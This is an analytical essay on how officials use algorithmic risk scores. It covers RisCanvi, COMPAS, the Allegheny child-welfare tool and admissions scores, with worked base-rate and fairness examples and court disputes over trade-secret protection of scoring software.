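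Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or be violent. According to Euronews, staff interview prisoners every six months and score 43 factors, such as education, addiction and history of violence. More than 100 validators review the data, and the result is red for high risk, yellow for medium or green for low. When a prisoner applies for parole, the judge receives this result in a report that also covers the prisoner's behaviour in custody.

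In 2024 Eticas published an audit of RisCanvi based on interviews with prisoners, lawyers and psychologists, and on data about 3,600 people released in 2015. Eticas found "substantial deficiencies" in its reliability, and reported that prisoners did not know about the system and that many of the staff who used it did not trust it. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led RisCanvi's development and has also advised on VioGén, replied that it reduces mistakes in release decisions and helps professionals work together. He added that it had changed a good deal since 2015. From 2016 it distinguished between kinds of harm, such as self-harm and violence against other prisoners, which he believes reduced the number of people wrongly classed as likely reoffenders.

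His objection to the old data is reasonable. A separate audit by the firm Dribia of the Catalan justice ministry's data from 2015 to 2020 found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality. But it also found that, even after the changes, RisCanvi failed to flag prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend, and underestimated the risk of self-harm among women and young people.

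Euronews's coverage of the two audits gives no override rate for either system. Eticas' director, Gemma Galdon Clavell, said no one had measured how staff handle RisCanvi's suggestions. Eticas criticised VioGén because police almost never change its result, and RisCanvi partly because it fails to reduce discretion. If the criticism of RisCanvi is right, Catalan staff still use a good deal of their own judgement, which could help or harm prisoners.

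### Allegheny County: staff who resisted wrong scores

Child welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a score from a family screening tool and decide whether to refer a report for investigation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of how the workers use the tool.

Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that caseworkers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on the screen was a wrong estimate of the risk, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. This is stronger evidence of independent judgement than an overall agreement rate, because workers who followed scores blindly would have followed wrong ones as often as right ones. The workers did not necessarily catch every error or know that a score was wrong. They may have formed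 a different view from the other information about the family.

In a 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the tool alone would have produced. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children were screened in was 9% with the workers' judgement and would have been 20% under the tool alone. The narrower gap does not by itself show that more of the decisions were right, since that depends on which children were in danger. Human discretion worked in the opposite direction in Kentucky, where Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants.

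### College admissions: two scores for the same person

Most studies compare decisions made with and without a score. Lee and colleagues tested whether it mattered which score people saw. At a selective American university, they built two models from past admissions decisions, one trained on a single year's applicants and the other on two years'. Both models scored applicants by rank from 1 to 10 and were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw, so some applicants appeared stronger or weaker by chance.

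Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), a difference that could easily be due to chance. If officers were relying on the score, one would expect the effect to grow steadily with the gap between the two scores, but it did not. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model did not meaningfully affect decisions.

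Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the result is less reassuring for an individual applicant than it sounds. An increase of 0.42 percentage points raises that chance by roughly a tenth, and the data cannot rule out an increase of about one point, which would raise it by a quarter. The study does rule out the large effects that would follow if officers had adopted whatever score they saw.

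In the same data, the match between scores and decisions doesn't establish that officers used the scores. Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores mattered to the decisions. But the models had learned to predict the university's decisions from grades, essays and activities, which officers also read, so the scores would have matched the outcomes fairly well even if every officer had ignored them.

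Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether officers paid little attention to the scores or used them but discounted small differences. When the two models disagreed, the gap averaged about two ranks, so the experiment does not show what would happen if an applicant's score fell from 9 to 2. It also does not measure the effect of having a score at all, since every applicant had one.

### Why the settings differ

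| Who decides | Time | Other information | Cost of departing from the score | What the score affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish police (VioGén) | At least a couple of hours for a first report; heavy caseloads afterwards | Interviews, witnesses, police databases | Officer must find signs beyond the form; a higher level requires more protection | Compulsory protection measures |
| Basque judges (EPV) | Sometimes under an hour | Police report, sometimes statements | Judge must answer a rating nobody can explain | Evidence for a protective order |
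| Catalan parole judges (RisCanvi) | Not reported | Prison history and behaviour | Not reported | Part of a parole report |
| Allegheny hotline workers | Not reported | Details of the call and the family | Sometimes a supervisor's approval | Recommendation on whether to investigate |
| Admissions officers | Limited by rising application numbers | Essays, references, school record | No formal cost | Order of review; no automatic result |

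Admissions officers had the most freedom to disregard a score. They had plenty of other material, no cut-off to overcome and no need to justify themselves to a supervisor. They responded only slightly to the scores, as one would expect under those conditions, but Lee and colleagues did not vary the conditions, so they cannot say which one mattered.

Lack of time is not an obvious explanation for why officers follow the score. A Spanish officer may spend hours on a first report, far longer than many American judges spend on bail, and still leave the risk level unchanged. Escarraman's interview lasted about five hours and ended in a rating of "negligible". A long interview helps only if the officer learns something that the form leaves out and feels able to act on it. The Basque judge had less time but did have a description of the stalking.

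The difficulty of an override does not by itself determine whether people follow the score either. Allegheny's workers resisted wrong scores even when they needed approval. Getting approval is a one-time task for the worker, while an officer who raises a woman's risk level to "extreme" commits colleagues to guarding her day and night until the danger falls. In a station with too few officers, other women may get less protection as a result. An officer could therefore hesitate to raise the level even while believing that the software has underestimated the danger. Training officers to be more sceptical of the software would then do little to change the level, because the station would still be short of staff.

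## Can a judge or official tell when a score is wrong?

A judge who is free to override a risk score has to decide which scores to override, and she can't learn from the outcome of a single case whether its score was wrong. If a defendant is given a 21% risk of violence and commits none, that fits the score, because 79% of such people would commit none if the score were accurate. She may catch a wrong entry in his criminal record, or know something about him that the formula leaves out. But to find out whether 21% is the right figure, somebody has to follow hundreds of similar people after their release.

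### What "high risk" means in numbers

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent offence if released. An instrument flags 60 of those 100 as "high risk", along with 225 of the other 900.

| | Would offend | Would not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged "high risk" | 60 | 225 | 285 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 675 | 715 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 285 people flagged, 60 would offend, or 21%. Of the 715 others, 40 would, or about 6%. The flag is informative, but nearly four in five of the people flagged would not offend. These numbers are realistic. The flag multiplies the odds of violence by 2.4, about as much as the Public Safety Assessment's violence flag did in New Mexico. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) gives a violent rearrest rate of 11% in COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, close to the 10% in this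 example.

Other true statements about the same instrument could give a judge a different impression. It flags 60% of the violent offenders, does not flag 75% of everyone else, and is right about 73.5% of all defendants. A judge in a hurry might mistake any of these figures for the chance that a flagged defendant will offend. An instrument that flagged nobody would be right 90% of the time. COMPAS ranks can mislead too, since a defendant ranked 8 out of 10 could belong to a group in which about a fifth offend, but the rank looks like 80%.

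The label would also mean a different risk in a court where violent offending is more common. If 300 of 1,000 defendants there would offend, and the instrument still flagged 60% of them and 25% of the rest, it would flag 180 people who would offend and 175 who would not, so "high risk" would mean a 51% risk. Even a judge who knows both error rates cannot tell whether the label means a 21% or a 51% risk unless she also knows how common violent offending is among the defendants she sees.

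### How people read the labels

People tend to overestimate the risk of rare outcomes. Lin and colleagues repeatedly told participants what share of a group had reoffended, but when the share was low, participants still overestimated the risk. Professional judges may do the same. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that experiments have found judges neglecting such base rates when deciding written cases.

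Verbal labels make a wrong score even harder to detect. *Improving Our Risk Communication* (Blais, Babchishin and Hanson, 2021) reports that practitioners and decision makers strongly prefer labels such as "low" and "high" but hardly agree on what they mean. The label can also depend on the instrument. When researchers scored 468 people with a history of sexual offending on five instruments, fewer than 5% were rated high risk on all five or low risk on all five. In another sample, two instruments put people in the same category between 23% and 71% of the time, depending on the pair. A judge normally sees only one label and cannot tell from it whether another instrument would have produced a different one.

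Blais and colleagues tested a system that ties each label to a number. Its lowest level means a less than 5% risk of reconviction within two years, and its highest means a risk of 85% or more. This should help, but *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* cautions that people also understand percentages and ranks differently.

It is harder to show that judges misread labels in real cases. In Cook County, Illinois, more than half of "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, according to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*. Reform advocates thought judges were probably overestimating the danger, but the judges may have understood the risk and considered it too high for release. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that Kentucky judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants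 and higher risk for Black ones. That would explain their uneven overrides, though overrides alone don't show how judges understood the label.

Research on young offenders gives more direct evidence of what officials think, because judges and probation staff gave their own estimates of the chance of reoffending. The higher their estimate, the more often they chose to place the young person outside the home. But the risk category had no simple relationship with confinement, apparently because each official had their own idea of what the category meant.

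### What it takes to check a score

Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, argues that courts should test risk evidence as strictly as other expert evidence. An expert would have to show that the score predicts the outcome the law cares about, over the relevant period, for people like the defendant. Officials usually have only part of what they would need to check this:

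| What the official needs | Does the official usually have it? |
|---|---|
| The outcome and the period | The name of the outcome, but the exact definition may be only in a manual |
| The comparison group | Often not; Loomis's printout did not make it clear |
| The share of people with this score who offend | Seldom, since few validation studies report calibration |
| The inputs | Often in American courts, but Basque judges may see only a total |
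| What the formula leaves out | Only with a full list of inputs, such as the one published for the Public Safety Assessment |

The period a score covers matters because many instruments estimate risk over several years, while detention before trial is much shorter. The outcome it predicts matters because an instrument may count a simple assault as violence when the law requires something more serious. Old figures can also be misleading, since crime rates, policing and alternatives to prison change. Slobogin proposes that an independent body check each instrument for the whole jurisdiction, leaving the judge to check whether someone applied it properly to the defendant.

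The inputs are the easiest part of a score to check. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the COMPAS questionnaire includes questions about whether a person's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. The defendant can say whether the recorded answers are right, but there may not be time to ask him. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* reports that a pretrial hearing lasts two to five minutes.

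### Why rearrest is an imperfect measure

Most validation studies count people as reoffenders if police arrest them again or a court convicts them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes never enter the records, and that the number missing depends partly on police resources.

Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime. Police arrest half of these offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, so the rearrest rates are 15% and 7.5%. An instrument that estimates rearrest correctly will rate the first group as twice as risky, although both are equally likely to offend. A validation study would not reveal this error, because it would compare the scores with the same arrests. Police also arrest some innocent people, so a rearrest rate can overstate reoffending as well as understate it.

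Missed court dates are a better measure than new arrests, since they depend much less on how many officers patrol an area. A judge who knows the local police may suspect that a score for new arrests is too high, but she has no way to work out by how much.

### From a group to one person

Some American courts have refused to consider group statistics about risk. A justice of Minnesota's supreme court called figures about other people's violence irrelevant to the defendant, and courts in Virginia, Tennessee and Indiana have excluded such evidence because it was not individualized. Slobogin replies that nearly all expert knowledge comes from studying other people, including what a psychiatrist knows about the symptoms of schizophrenia. Without the statistics, a judge would rely on her own untested generalisations about people like the defendant.

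However, a group rate supports only a limited claim about one person. In the example, 21% is the judge's best estimate if she knows only that a man is flagged. Suppose she also knows that he committed his assaults in his twenties and has since had a stroke that left him barely able to walk. He belongs to a much smaller group with a lower risk, for which nobody has a figure. She should lower her estimate, even though 21% is correct for the 285 people as a whole. If she raises it because his record is long, she is probably counting the record twice. Slobogin cites research showing that adjustments to a computed risk often make it less accurate, partly for this reason.

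He would have experts say that the defendant shares characteristics with a group, and then state what percentage of that group commits a particular offence within a particular time if nobody intervenes. He would also ban the labels "high", "medium" and "low" unless the expert can tie them to figures or another identifiable standard.

A judge's best reason to disagree with a score is that she knows something the formula leaves out. But judges may make little use of such knowledge. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes models trained on individual judges' decisions and finds that small formulas using court data can generally reproduce those decisions. In an earlier experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of participants.

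Judges can also give recorded facts the wrong weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The judges tended to be too lenient with high-risk people facing a minor charge and too harsh with low-risk people facing a serious one.

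Judges may still be good at spotting exceptions. Strokes are rare among defendants, so a formula could match nearly all of a judge's decisions even if she noticed every stroke.

### Experiments on spotting errors

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether lay people could judge the accuracy of a score. The 554 American participants each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or face a new arrest before trial. Some also saw a risk score, and everyone earned more for better estimates. Seeing the score reduced the false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%. The score alone would have produced a rate of 10.1%, so on average participants raised the rate when they departed from the score.

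Participants then rated their own confidence and the score's accuracy and fairness. The more confident they were, the worse they had done. The score happened to be much more accurate for some participants' defendants than for others', but their accuracy ratings did not reflect this. Their fairness ratings also did not reflect how its false positive rates differed between Black and white defendants.

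Their failure is not surprising, since they did not learn what the defendants went on to do. Judges seldom get such feedback systematically either. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a second experiment, in which some participants learned the outcome after every case. In all, 1,156 people made predictions about defendants and 732 about loans, with 40 cases each. Those who learned the outcomes still could not tell how accurate the score was, and they predicted less accurately than people who saw only the score. After the first outcome, many began to give estimates of 0% or 100%, as if a person who stayed out of trouble must have posed no risk.

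The most accurate participants made their own estimate before seeing the score and then revised it. Even they tended to rate the instrument as more accurate when it had been less accurate. People who judge the instrument's accuracy this poorly would do best to accept every score. Only ten participants in the first experiment said they had followed the score completely, but they earned the most on average. If officials did the same, however, nobody would be checking the scores.

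People might predict as well as a score without seeing it. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, gave lay people five facts about each of 50 defendants from Broward County and asked who would reoffend. The lay people were right about 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula with only two features did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. Green and Chen object that individuals did worse than COMPAS, and that people matched it only when the researchers pooled their answers.

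Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and found much the same result under the original conditions, which included telling participants after every answer whether they were right. When they used violent rearrest as the outcome, which had a base rate of 11%, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it.

This gap exaggerates how badly people distinguish between defendants. Lin and colleagues counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction of rearrest, so people who overestimated everyone's risk did badly even if they ranked the defendants sensibly. Predicting that nobody would be violent would also have scored 89%.

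Testing how well people rank others by risk is more informative. In one dataset, participants received ten further facts about each person, such as work and drinking problems. The half they ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who went on to reoffend, compared with 74% for the half ranked riskiest by the LSI-R, the instrument in the *Malenchik* case. A random half would include about 50%. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results.

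Slobogin takes these findings to suggest that judges would do much worse without a valid instrument. All the extra facts in the experiment were relevant to risk, while real case files also contain distractions. But judges have experience that the participants lacked, and nobody in these experiments could see or question a defendant.

### The COMPAS dispute

The news organisation ProPublica produced the Florida analysis that the Wisconsin court cited in *Loomis*. In 2016 it compared the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County with what they did over the next two years. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, wrongly high ratings were nearly twice as common among Black defendants who did not reoffend as among white defendants who did not, and wrongly low ratings were nearly twice as common among white defendants who reoffended as among Black defendants who did. Northpointe replied that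 its scores had predictive parity, meaning that people with the same rating reoffend at about the same rate whatever their race.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of people rated "high" and 20% of people rated "low" are rearrested, but the overall rearrest rate is 50% in one group and 40% in the other.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 400 |
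| Rated "high" | 750, of whom 450 rearrested | 500, of whom 300 rearrested |
| Rated "low" | 250, of whom 50 rearrested | 500, of whom 100 rearrested |
| Not rearrested but rated "high" | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| Rearrested but rated "low" | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

Each label means the same risk in both groups, so the instrument is calibrated for both. But among people who stay out of trouble, those in Group A are nearly twice as likely to have a "high" rating.

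A better formula could reduce the errors, but it could not make each label indicate the same risk in both groups while also making the error rates equal. A "high" label multiplies the odds of rearrest by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of future arrestees who get the label divided by the share of everyone else who get it. If the error rates are the same in both groups, so is this ratio. The groups start with different odds, so multiplying both by the same ratio leaves them different, and "high" indicates a different risk in each group. The same is true of "low". The only exceptions are when the groups have equal base rates or the instrument makes no mistakes.

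People therefore have to choose which kind of equality matters more. In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green (2020) interprets the result as a conflict between ideas of equality as well as between statistical measures.

The parties also disagree about the base rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score that corresponds to the same chance of rearrest in both groups will exaggerate Black defendants' risk of offending. Correcting for that could make the score both fairer and more accurate. The proof would still hold for arrests, but the base rates for offending might be closer together, or even equal. A judge cannot tell from one Black defendant's file whether this disparity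 in arrests has inflated his "high" score.

### Do explanations and training help?

Explaining a score may not help an official see when it deserves less weight. In Green and Chen's second experiment, participants who saw which facts had raised or lowered each score predicted no better than participants who saw only the score. Those given explanations relied on the score more when it was more accurate for loans, but for defendants they relied on it more when it was less accurate.

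Eight sitting US state judges thought aloud about pretrial cases while using another kind of explanation, which showed how the instrument's output would change if a fact about the defendant were different. At first the judges mistook these hypothetical changes for real ones, and the explanations did not alter their decisions. Eight judges are too few to show that such explanations never help, but judges would seem to need at least some training to read them.

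Knowing an algorithm's error rates does not necessarily make people cautious. *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process* (2023) reports that participants' confidence in an algorithm's decisions stayed high when they knew its error rates, and also when it was less reliable. Transparency did not significantly raise their confidence.

The results are more promising for explanations written by language models, at least when an algorithm chooses which ones people see. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted reoffending with an AI model's advice and a language model's analysis of that advice. They were more accurate when an algorithm chose which parts of the analysis to show them than when they saw all of it. This doesn't show that they became better at finding mistakes themselves, and there seems to be no comparable experiment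 with judges.

Researchers know little about how much training judges receive or how well they understand scores. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) surveyed judges about risk assessment and also considered whether judges' use of it depends on treatment resources. If it does, training alone would change little where judges have no programme to offer low-risk offenders.

*Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making* describes a survey that asked 146 American professionals, only about 12 of them judges, what they would do in hypothetical cases. Structured guidelines did not change how likely they were to favour release without bail.

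## How does secrecy keep a score from being questioned?

Whoever owns a risk assessment instrument decides how much to tell other people about it. Someone who wants to question a score may need four kinds of material that owners often withhold:

| Material | What someone could check with it |
|---|---|
| Weights and cut-offs | How much a wrong entry changed the score |
| Source code (the program's instructions) | Whether the software calculates what its makers describe |
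| Training data (the past cases behind the formula) | Whether they included people like the person scored, and what counted as reoffending |
| Validation results | How often people with this score went on to offend |

Companies usually justify withholding this material by calling it a trade secret. Governments that own their instruments sometimes withhold it too, and may give no reason.

### How a formula becomes a trade secret

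An EU directive protects information as a trade secret if people in the field do not generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. American law is similar. Moore (2017), in *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice*, points out that a company does not have to apply for this protection, which lasts as long as the secrecy does. To get a patent, a company would have to describe its invention publicly. Moore adds that a formula is an abstract idea, which nobody can patent. That may be too absolute, since COMPAS's owner was trying to patent its model by 2020.

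No official therefore examines the secrecy claim when it is made. A simple weighted sum can qualify for protection as easily as a complex program, and a court considers whether either deserves it only if someone challenges the claim.

When an agency licenses scoring software, the contract can forbid it to disclose the vendor's confidential material, so an official asked for the weights can answer that they belong to the vendor. In 2019 researchers from several civil society groups studied automated systems in Poland and five other countries and obtained no source code. Krzysztof Izdebski, whose foundation co-wrote the study, says in Dziennik.pl's *Bot zamiast sędziego?* that agencies often cited outside firms' copyright, and that often even officials could not see the code.

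Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, says that every agency using its instruments has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. If so, the secrecy mainly affects the person scored and the courts. Wisconsin's justices learned little about how COMPAS worked, although the state's corrections department was using it.

### Glenn Rodríguez's disputed answer

In 2016 a parole board in New York refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation and a high COMPAS score. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), a New York Times opinion piece by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, reports that he found an error in one of the inputs, a staff member's answer to a question about disciplinary problems. But he did not know how much weight COMPAS gave each input, so he could not show how the error had affected his score, and he could not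 persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017 he returned to the board with the same score and argued for parole in spite of it. The board agreed, and he left prison in May.

To work out whether the wrong answer mattered, Rodríguez needed to know its weight and how far his raw score was from the cut-off. Suppose the answer had added 0.3 to his raw score. Correcting it would have moved him from "high" to "medium" if he was 0.2 above the cut-off for "high", but not if he was 0.5 above. An official who assumes that one answer out of many makes no difference has little reason to reopen the file, and Rodríguez could not prove that this one did.

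Wexler blames the score for the first refusal and believes he might have gone home much earlier if he could have contested the score. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the board later released him with the score unchanged.

He could also have learned the effect of the error without seeing any weights, if someone with the software had changed the answer and read off the new score. According to Northpointe, the prison authorities had all the information they needed to do this. One recalculation would have revealed very little about the formula, although thousands might reveal most of it. A right to a recalculation would not help a prisoner who accepts that every answer is correct but thinks one of the questions should not count.

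### Wexler's case against the privilege

An evidentiary privilege lets someone withhold relevant evidence from a court. The best-known example protects what clients tell their lawyers. Many American courts apply a similar privilege to trade secrets, but Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that they should not do so in criminal cases. She finds no historical basis for the practice, and argues that it harms defendants and gives companies more protection than trade secret law was meant to give. That law exists to stop competitors from profiting from somebody else's investment, and defence lawyers do not compete with the companies whose evidence they request.

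Wexler also compares criminal with civil cases. When one company sues another, the judge often orders disclosure of trade secrets under a protective order, which limits who may see the secrets and what those people may do with them. A company fighting over money can therefore get better access to a rival's software than a defendant facing life in prison gets to the software used against him. Wexler would let judges impose a protective order in criminal cases "and nothing more".

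Vendors argue that disclosure would discourage investment. The developer of TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA, has told courts across the United States that giving defence lawyers its source code would cause irreparable harm, because competitors could steal the code. Natalie Ram's *Innovating Criminal Justice* argues that well-designed criminal justice tools do not depend on secrecy. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) supports her view, since a philanthropy paid for it and anyone can look up its weights. But the PSA only adds up nine factors, and DNA software is much harder to write, so the PSA is weaker evidence that other tools would exist without secrecy. The investment argument is much weaker against a protective order than against publication, because the order forbids the defence's expert to share the code.

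Another objection to disclosure, which Moore mentions for algorithms in general, is that people who know the formula will manipulate their scores. This objection is weak for an instrument based on age and criminal record, because a defendant cannot change either by learning how many points each adds. It is stronger for a questionnaire about attitudes, and stronger still for fraud detection, where a dishonest claimant could keep every figure just below the level that triggers a check. Even there, the risk of manipulation is a reason to hide the weights but not how often the system wrongly flags honest people, because publishing that rate would not help anyone cheat.

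Even with a protective order, the defendant needs an expert who can read the code, and the order may stop that expert from telling the next defendant about a fault. Each defence team then has to find the same fault again.

Courts could make the change without legislation. Samuelson (2017) notes in *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases* that judges created the privilege in most states, so they can also correct it. Wexler (2025) reports that sponsors of the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act have twice proposed writing Wexler's position into federal law, but neither bill passed.

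### Two rulings on the same DNA software

The main American rulings on this privilege concern TrueAllele, software that interprets samples containing several people's DNA. It estimates how much more probable the sample is if the defendant contributed to it than if a stranger did. The argument about access is the same as for risk scores, although TrueAllele's estimate is evidence about a past crime rather than a forecast.

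In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), prosecutors in California had charged Martell Chubbs with a murder committed in 1977. One laboratory had estimated that about 1 in 10,000 Black people would share the DNA profile it found, but a program called TrueAllele calculated that a match with Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. His lawyers wanted to know how the program had arrived at that figure. The trial judge ordered the company that developed it to disclose the source code and excluded the evidence when the company refused. An appeal court reversed this decision, holding that Chubbs had not shown specifically why he needed the code to test the program.

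Wexler believes that this was the first time an American court had upheld a trade secret privilege in a criminal case, and by 2017 prosecutors and vendors were citing it around the country. Another Californian, Billy Ray Johnson, received life without parole for burglaries and sexual assaults that he says he did not commit. The evidence against him included TrueAllele results. His lawyer offered to sign a protective order, but the court refused to let the defence see the code.

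A New Jersey appeal court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Corey Pickett was facing trial for a fatal shooting. The company had offered to let his expert inspect the code, but would allow only handwritten notes and impose liability of $1 million for a leak. It also argued that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years at ten lines an hour. The court ordered access to the code under a protective order, together with records of testing, design and reported bugs. Errors that outsiders had found by reading the code of other DNA programs influenced its decision. One expert had found that New York City's program dropped some data from its calculations without alerting the user.

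Both courts required the defendant to show a particular need for the code, but they differed on what was enough to show it. The California court expected Chubbs to explain why existing studies of TrueAllele's results were not enough, which is difficult for someone who has not seen how the program works. The New Jersey court accepted errors in similar programs as a good reason to examine the code. Its approach seems better suited to software, because a study can show that a program usually works and still miss a fault that appears only in unusual cases.

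People who dispute risk scores are usually in a weaker position than Chubbs or Pickett, because the scores mostly come up at bail, sentencing or parole hearings, where the full rules of a trial do not apply. The defence has no clear right to demand the code at these hearings, so the vendor may never have to claim a privilege.

### Houston's teachers and a different remedy

Houston's school district used scores from a system called EVAAS to decide which teachers should lose their jobs. The system estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and SAS, the software company that owned it, treated its method as a trade secret. A federal judge in Texas suggested a way to protect people without exposing the secret.

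In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. HISD* (2017), the teachers argued that they had no way to tell whether their scores were right. The district did not check the scores itself. It also would not promptly correct a mistake, because SAS would have had to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would have cost extra and could have changed other teachers' scores. Even the teachers' expert, who had much better access to the computer code than an individual teacher would, could not reproduce the scores.

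Judge Stephen Smith sent to trial the claim that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure. He did not order SAS to disclose anything, reasoning that if secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy that relies on them and leave the trade secrets intact. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that the teachers could not verify.

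This puts the burden on the public body that chooses the product. A vendor may keep its formula secret, but it risks losing customers who need to justify their decisions. However, the ruling is a limited model for courts that use risk scores. It came before a trial, so the judge had not finally decided the claim. Many of the teachers also had contracts that gave them a legally protected interest in their jobs, whereas American prisoners generally have a weaker claim to parole. The teachers said they had lost their jobs largely because of the scores, while a judge who receives a risk score can say, as Horne did, that it was one consideration among several.

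### Reconstructing COMPAS from outside

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula from the scores it produced. They assumed that the formula adds up separate parts, and that at most ages the person with the lowest raw score had almost nothing but age counting against them. The lowest scores at each age should then show what age alone contributes. They subtracted that amount from everyone's score and compared the remainder with each person's criminal history.

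Northpointe objected that Rudin, Wang and Coker had relied on an equation from its guide for practitioners, and said the equation was an informal description. The company also told them that COMPAS counts arrests, while they had counted charges. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they repeated part of the analysis with arrests and found a somewhat clearer pattern. They could not go further because they lacked the answers on education, work and drug use. They also pointed out that if researchers could mistake the equation for the real formula, officials reading the guide could too.

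Rudin and colleagues list people with long criminal histories but low violence scores, which may be evidence of mistakes. Staff may have entered the wrong data, or the formula may give those histories less weight than one would expect. An outsider cannot tell which without the formula and the inputs, but a clerk who had both could find out by recalculating the score.

Rudin and colleagues mainly argue that the public gets nothing in return for this secrecy. Northpointe itself says that COMPAS uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with a small number of adjusted variables. Rudin and colleagues cite research in which very simple rules predicted reoffending about as well as the most complex models. One rule predicts an arrest if a person has more than three earlier offences, is a man aged 19 or 20, or is aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences. They do not recommend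 using this rule, but point out that people can criticise it because they can see what it computes. For example, someone could object that it predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no earlier offences.

Northpointe's representatives replied that COMPAS contains many scales for different purposes, each grounded in criminological theory. This is a fair point about the questionnaire, which staff also use to plan treatment, but it does not explain why the risk formula has to be secret. Rudin and colleagues found no credible evidence that the theory improves the predictions, and their comparison with simple rules is hard to rebut. A company could publish the weights and still charge for training staff and maintaining software.

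Secrecy may also make it harder for judges to combine a score with other facts. Suppose a defendant has just completed a new drug treatment programme that the formula ignores. If the judge knows that a missed court date counts for one point and a pending charge for three, she can at least compare the programme with those factors. If she sees only that he ranks 8 out of 10, she has to guess how the programme compares. Rudin and colleagues argue that she will then either ignore the score or largely base her decision on it without understanding it.

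They also report that officials in Broward County used a score designed for parole to decide whom to release before trial. People are more likely to notice an error like that if they know what each score measures, even though the error has nothing to do with the weights.

### Governments that withhold

A government that owns its instrument has no competitors to fear, but it may disclose no more than a company would.

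In Massachusetts, the parole board and the vendor both withheld information. José Rodriguez, who was serving a life sentence for a murder he committed as a juvenile, challenged a denial of parole partly because the board had used the LS/CMI, a tool related to the LSI-R. EPIC, a privacy organisation that supported his appeal, argued that the tool was probably less accurate for people imprisoned since their youth, whose lives differ greatly from those of most prisoners. EPIC also said that the state did not require independent local testing.

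At the hearing in *Rodriguez v. Massachusetts Parole Board* (2022), Justice Dalila Wendlandt asked how using an unknown, proprietary algorithm could avoid being arbitrary when it "could be a random number generator as far as I know", EPIC reports. She also noted that the applicant was the only one who had to rely on outside studies to find out how the tool worked. The state's highest court nevertheless upheld the board's refusal of parole, and its ruling did not give Massachusetts prisoners a right to the formula.

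A government can publish a good deal about a risk score and still leave outsiders unable to check it. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System (OASys) since the early 2000s. The Ministry of Justice has released its own studies of how well the system predicts reoffending, including technical details of some of its formulas. But the researchers Melissa Hamilton and Pamela Ugwudike complained in 2023 that independent researchers could not get the data they needed to test it. Readers of the ministry's studies have to trust its choice of cases and its definition of reoffending.

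Poland's prison service has released much less about PSORR, which it has used for more than a year to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. A prison educator, a psychologist and a security officer answer its questions separately, and the software produces a risk between 20% and 100%. The result can affect a prisoner's work, temporary leave and chances of early release. In December 2025 the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish organisation, asked the justice minister for the source code, a full list of factors, their weights, the rates of false positives and false negatives, and the opinions of the experts consulted.

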